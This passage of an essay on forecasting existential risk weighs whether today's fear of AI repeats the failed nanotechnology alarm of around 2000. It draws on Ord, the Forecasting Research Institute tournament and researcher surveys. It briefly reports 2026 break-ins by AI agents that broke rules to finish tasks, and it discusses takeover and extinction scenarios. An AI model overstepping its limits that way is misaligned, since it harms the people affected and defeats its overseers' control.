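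One error is to dismiss a danger because the people who believe in it seem odd. Some early futurists were easy to dismiss this way because they froze their dead and renamed themselves after their hopes. But den Otter, who hoped to become a superintelligence himself, ranked superintelligence above nanotechnology as a danger in 1999, which is now the more common view among people who study these risks. Oddness is a fair reason to give less weight to someone's unsupported opinion, but not to an argument that others can check. Yudkowsky describes a lawyer who invented his own theory of physics without knowing the mathematics, and that ignorance was a better reason to doubt him than his profession.

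The same caution applies to accusing people of bias. In a study of political arguments that Yudkowsky cites, people who knew more about politics were more prone to bias, because they had more arguments to use against evidence they disliked. He advises critics to find the factual errors first, asking, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" In the case of nanotechnology in 1999, there was a factual error, because the missing knowledge was much larger than 100 kilobytes.

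## How much should this record count against today's rankings of risk?

Recent rankings of the threats to human survival mostly put AI first. Around 2000, Yudkowsky and Bostrom put nanotechnology first, but molecular assemblers have not killed anyone since. Some critics therefore suspect that AI is now overrated in the same way. The early record is a good reason to distrust exact dates and near-certainty about doom, but it is only weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

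### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. He gave 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share our goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. He assumed that people would make serious efforts to reduce the risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures were meant to "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability".

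In February 2024, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* described how each danger had changed but gave no new numbers, because none had shifted enough to matter on so rough a scale. Ord thought the risk from nuclear war had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire, and a major donor had stopped funding work on arms control. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

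Ord distinguished between dangers that people had reduced and dangers that had turned out to be smaller than expected. Climate change was both, because countries had cut their expected emissions and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme estimates of warming. Nanotechnology fell in the rankings because assemblers proved to be further away than people had thought, not because anyone had made them safe.

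Ord's view of AI has been harder to keep up to date. In 2024 he noted that language models were not naturally agents, so the scenario he had taken from Yudkowsky and Bostrom no longer applied directly. He also thought the models might level off near human ability, because they learn from human writing. By July 2026, when he talked to Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, an AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that would be able to take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

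### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers. The others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on questions about the next year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. For distant dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will say.

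The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe before 2100 that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. For extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 6% and 1%. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compares the forecasts for individual dangers with Ord's estimates. The table adds the estimates of the 2008 Oxford participants.

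| Source | What it measures | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |

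AI comes first in every row, although in 2008 it shared first place with nanotechnological weapons. Hadshar's comparison has no entry for nanotechnology. The order below AI is less settled. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', partly because his broader definition includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control.

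Neither group changed the other's mind much in four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

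The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. The median for extinction by AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This may be weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them had discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored well because they belonged to a small group.

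All such small percentages are sensitive to how people are asked to express them. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among people used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this in the tournament.

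### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology.

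Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The most and least accurate quarters of participants also had similar views on long-term risk. So the results don't show which group was closer to the truth about extinction.

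The superforecasters' low figure is hard to reconcile with a belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely by 2070. The institute defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as much. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 0.225%, which rose to 1% if they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. Together, those answers imply that the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most about 22%, because a 22% chance of a 1% risk already adds up to 0.22%. This calculation is rough, since the questions differed slightly and the medians may come from different people. But a superforecaster who now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely should raise their estimate most of the way to 1%, even without accepting any new argument about the danger.

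The next large batch of answers comes in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Newer surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. They questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. One version of a question about AI risk asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have been far more worried than the rest.

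Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and reported the view that such speculation distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied in October 2025 that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. The complaint about distraction may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether 5% is too high.

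The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper on a debate audience at Harvard, used a similar question and found a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. People who go to an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most researchers, though AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023.

The definition of disaster matters as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 dangers from AI over three rounds. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A single cyberattack could qualify on losses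 alone, so these figures can't be compared with Ord's.

### Is AI the new nanotechnology?

The case for comparing the earlier fear of nanotechnology with today's fear of AI starts with the people involved. Yudkowsky and Bostrom helped to popularise both fears. Yudkowsky expected disaster both times, though he was less sure about nanotechnology in 1999 than he later became about AI. The scenarios are also similar. In both, a technology arrives suddenly, multiplies or improves itself, and defeats every defence before anyone can learn from a mistake. They also overlap, since tournament participants who argued that AI could kill everyone listed nanobots as one way it might do so.

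Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the most careful version of this argument in 2022, when Yudkowsky had recently begun to write as if death from AI were virtually certain. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology forecast was relevant because Yudkowsky had held it after years of thought, and it was part of the reason he helped found an institute. Garfinkel's other examples included the institute's early predictions of when AI would arrive and Yudkowsky's belief in a sudden takeoff that would need little computing power. He also thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had gaps too large to justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time.

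Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, which he called "extremely high", and thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and admitted that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes.

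Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had disowned the early work. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Someone who has noticed a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but Garfinkel observed that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early errors mostly explain why he took so long to fear AI. They don't explain why he was so sure about nanotechnology, which is the error that would matter most if he were now too sure about AI.

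Another reply was that the sample was one-sided in a way that punishes original thinkers. One AI safety researcher wrote beneath the essay that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided big claims. This reader proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence without ignoring him. Suppose he is 90% sure of the ideas behind a research project and everyone else gives them 10%. Halve his figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight, and the result is:

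0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The project then looks about twice as promising as it would if nobody listened to him. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but said that whether to trust his probabilities was a separate question. I think both are right, because Yudkowsky was among the first to take several important questions seriously, but his numbers in 1999 were poor.

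The third reply is that other experts came to similar worries independently. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, warned of existential risk in May 2023. Neither belonged to the Extropians' circle, and both knew the technology from building it. No comparable group of chemists had come to fear assemblers. Hinton and Bengio had probably heard the older arguments by then, so their independence is only partial. The tournament's experts provide weaker support, because about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The 2023 survey drew on a much broader group, and its median of 5% supports serious concern but is far below Yudkowsky's certainty.

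Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 10% before considering Yudkowsky's warning, and thinks he is twice as likely to warn of a real danger as of a false one (the figures are invented). His warning should raise her estimate to about 18%. If his record persuades her that he is only 1.2 times as likely to warn of a real danger, her estimate should fall to about 12%. If she decides he is equally likely to warn either way, it should return to 10%. His past failures can cancel the increase from his warning, but they can't take her estimate below 10%, because a warning from a poor forecaster isn't evidence that AI is safe.

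### Five signs

Evidence about the technologies is more useful than the reputation of the people who fear them. Five signs are fairly easy to observe: a working system, heavy investment, measured progress, real incidents, and defences in use. Defences matter because people rarely pay for protection against something they consider imaginary.

A more recent warning, about "mirror life", is a useful test. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse this. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants while escaping immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to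 attack them. Some of the scientists had once hoped to make mirror cells. The group thought doing so would take at least a decade and recommended that nobody try.

| Sign | Nanotechnology in 2000 | AI in 2000 | AI in 2026 | Mirror life in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working system | No assembler | Narrow programs, such as chess players | General-purpose systems in wide use | No mirror cell, but some mirror enzymes |
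| Heavy investment | Hardly any for assemblers | Little for general AI | Enormous | Little |
| Measured progress | Researchers could move single atoms | Faster computers, but no good test of general ability | Rapid gains on many tests | Larger mirror molecules |
| Real incidents | None | None involving loss of control | Break-ins by AI agents | None |
| Defences in use | Draft guidelines | None | Monitoring and safeguards, with gaps | Some researchers have agreed not to build it |

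AI in 2026 shows all five signs, while nanotechnology in 2000 showed none of them clearly. AI has therefore already arrived, and the fear of it can no longer fade through the technology failing to appear. The comparison with nanotechnology is still a warning about confident forecasts of what AI will do next.

But by these signs, AI in 2000 looks almost the same as nanotechnology did. Someone who had used them then would have dismissed both fears and been wrong about how important AI would become. If the signs are missing, a danger is probably not close, but it may still come. The signs also tend to appear late. Once a technology has attracted enormous investment and caused real incidents, it is much harder to persuade people not to build it.

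Mirror life today also resembles nanotechnology in 2000, so critics could call the warning about it the next false alarm. I think this warning is stronger than Drexler's was in one respect, because scientists could design a mirror bacterium by reversing an ordinary one, while engineers would have to design a free-living assembler from scratch. Heeding the warning would also mean giving up little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without making a mirror cell.

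### The chance of extinction

None of the five signs measures the chance that a technology will kill everyone. Nuclear weapons have worked since 1945. Governments have spent vast sums on them, two of the weapons have destroyed cities, and there have been many accidents and false alarms. Yet the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about 50 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction. Ord knew of no established way for a war with present arsenals to kill everyone.

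People who agree on what AI can do still disagree about extinction. In a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already held opposing views. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

The tournament's teams had argued over several reasons for such a gap. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of hunting them down. Others answered that it might kill them as a side effect, by using up resources or changing the climate to suit its machines, and that it might need to succeed only once. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that AI agents will break rules to finish a task, but they don't help us judge whether a much more capable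 AI could or would kill people on remote islands.

### What to do differently

Forecasters should state dates and probabilities, and say in advance what would change their minds. Yudkowsky's forecast for nanotechnology would have been more useful if he had named something that laboratories ought to achieve by 2005 and promised to move his date if they didn't. Critics can reply that dated forecasts swing too much to be useful. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the programmer Andrej Karpathy going from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months. Wide ranges make such swings less harmful, because someone who says 2038 but allows for both next year and 2060 has less to revise after one surprising product. Conditions written beforehand also make it easier to tell whether a forecast moved because of evidence or a change of mood.

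Funders should spread money over several risks, because the order of the dangers has already changed once and could change again. The objection is that this wastes money if one danger is much greater than the others. In an extreme example from a reader of Garfinkel's essay, AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, so preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If AI has less than a 50% chance of killing everyone, the pandemic work keeps more than half of its value. Spending everything on one danger therefore makes sense only for someone who is extremely sure, and the early futurists' record is a reason not to be that sure.

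Money can be spread across several risks in unequal shares. Both groups in the tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, even though the superforecasters thought extinction by AI was very unlikely. But when the superforecasters were asked to allocate $50 billion as if nothing had yet been spent, they gave the most to nuclear risk in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded given what others were already spending. Ord also recommends dividing the work by date, with some people preparing for powerful AI to arrive within a year or two and others working on institutions that would take a decade to build.

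Some measures are useful whichever forecast is right. Ord's examples are cleaner indoor air and machines that read all the genetic material in a sample. Such machines could detect an unknown germ in waste water before anyone knew to look for it. Both measures should work against natural and engineered diseases, and cleaner air would also prevent colds and flu. Attackers would gain little from either. But broad measures can miss the greatest danger. Clean air, for example, would not stop an AI from stealing passwords. Broad measures are best used as a base, with separate work on dangers that need their own defences.

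Forecasters should also score themselves regularly and in public. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2026 it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, so anyone can see how views have moved (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Outsiders can also find mistakes. The institute corrected its report after readers noticed that it had misdescribed what one question measured (comments on *Introducing LEAP*).

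There are two good objections to relying on such scores. First, there was no link found in the tournament between short-term accuracy and any particular view of extinction, so a high score doesn't make someone an authority on extinction. Only time will reduce this problem. Second, scoring can reward people who make only safe predictions, though scorers can reduce this by giving everyone the same questions, as happened in the tournament.

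The last lesson is to be very careful about speeding up one dangerous technology to forestall another. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry AI because he expected nanowar by about 2015. If his plan had worked, humanity would have risked a rushed superintelligence to avoid a war that was not coming. People now make a similar case for building superintelligence before a rival country does. Ord told Wiblin that he didn't think this strategy could work, and that he would prefer a moratorium that ended only if society found a compelling reason to lift it. He accepted that a moratorium could backfire, for example if chips piled up while many developers waited just below the limit.

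Hurrying is sometimes right, as when the fast development of Covid-19 vaccines saved millions of lives. But unlike a failed vaccine, which leaves people roughly where they were, a failed superintelligence could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Anyone who proposes racing to build superintelligence should therefore have strong evidence that the other danger is real and close. In 2000 the evidence for nanowar was a forecast that nanotechnology would arrive within ten years.
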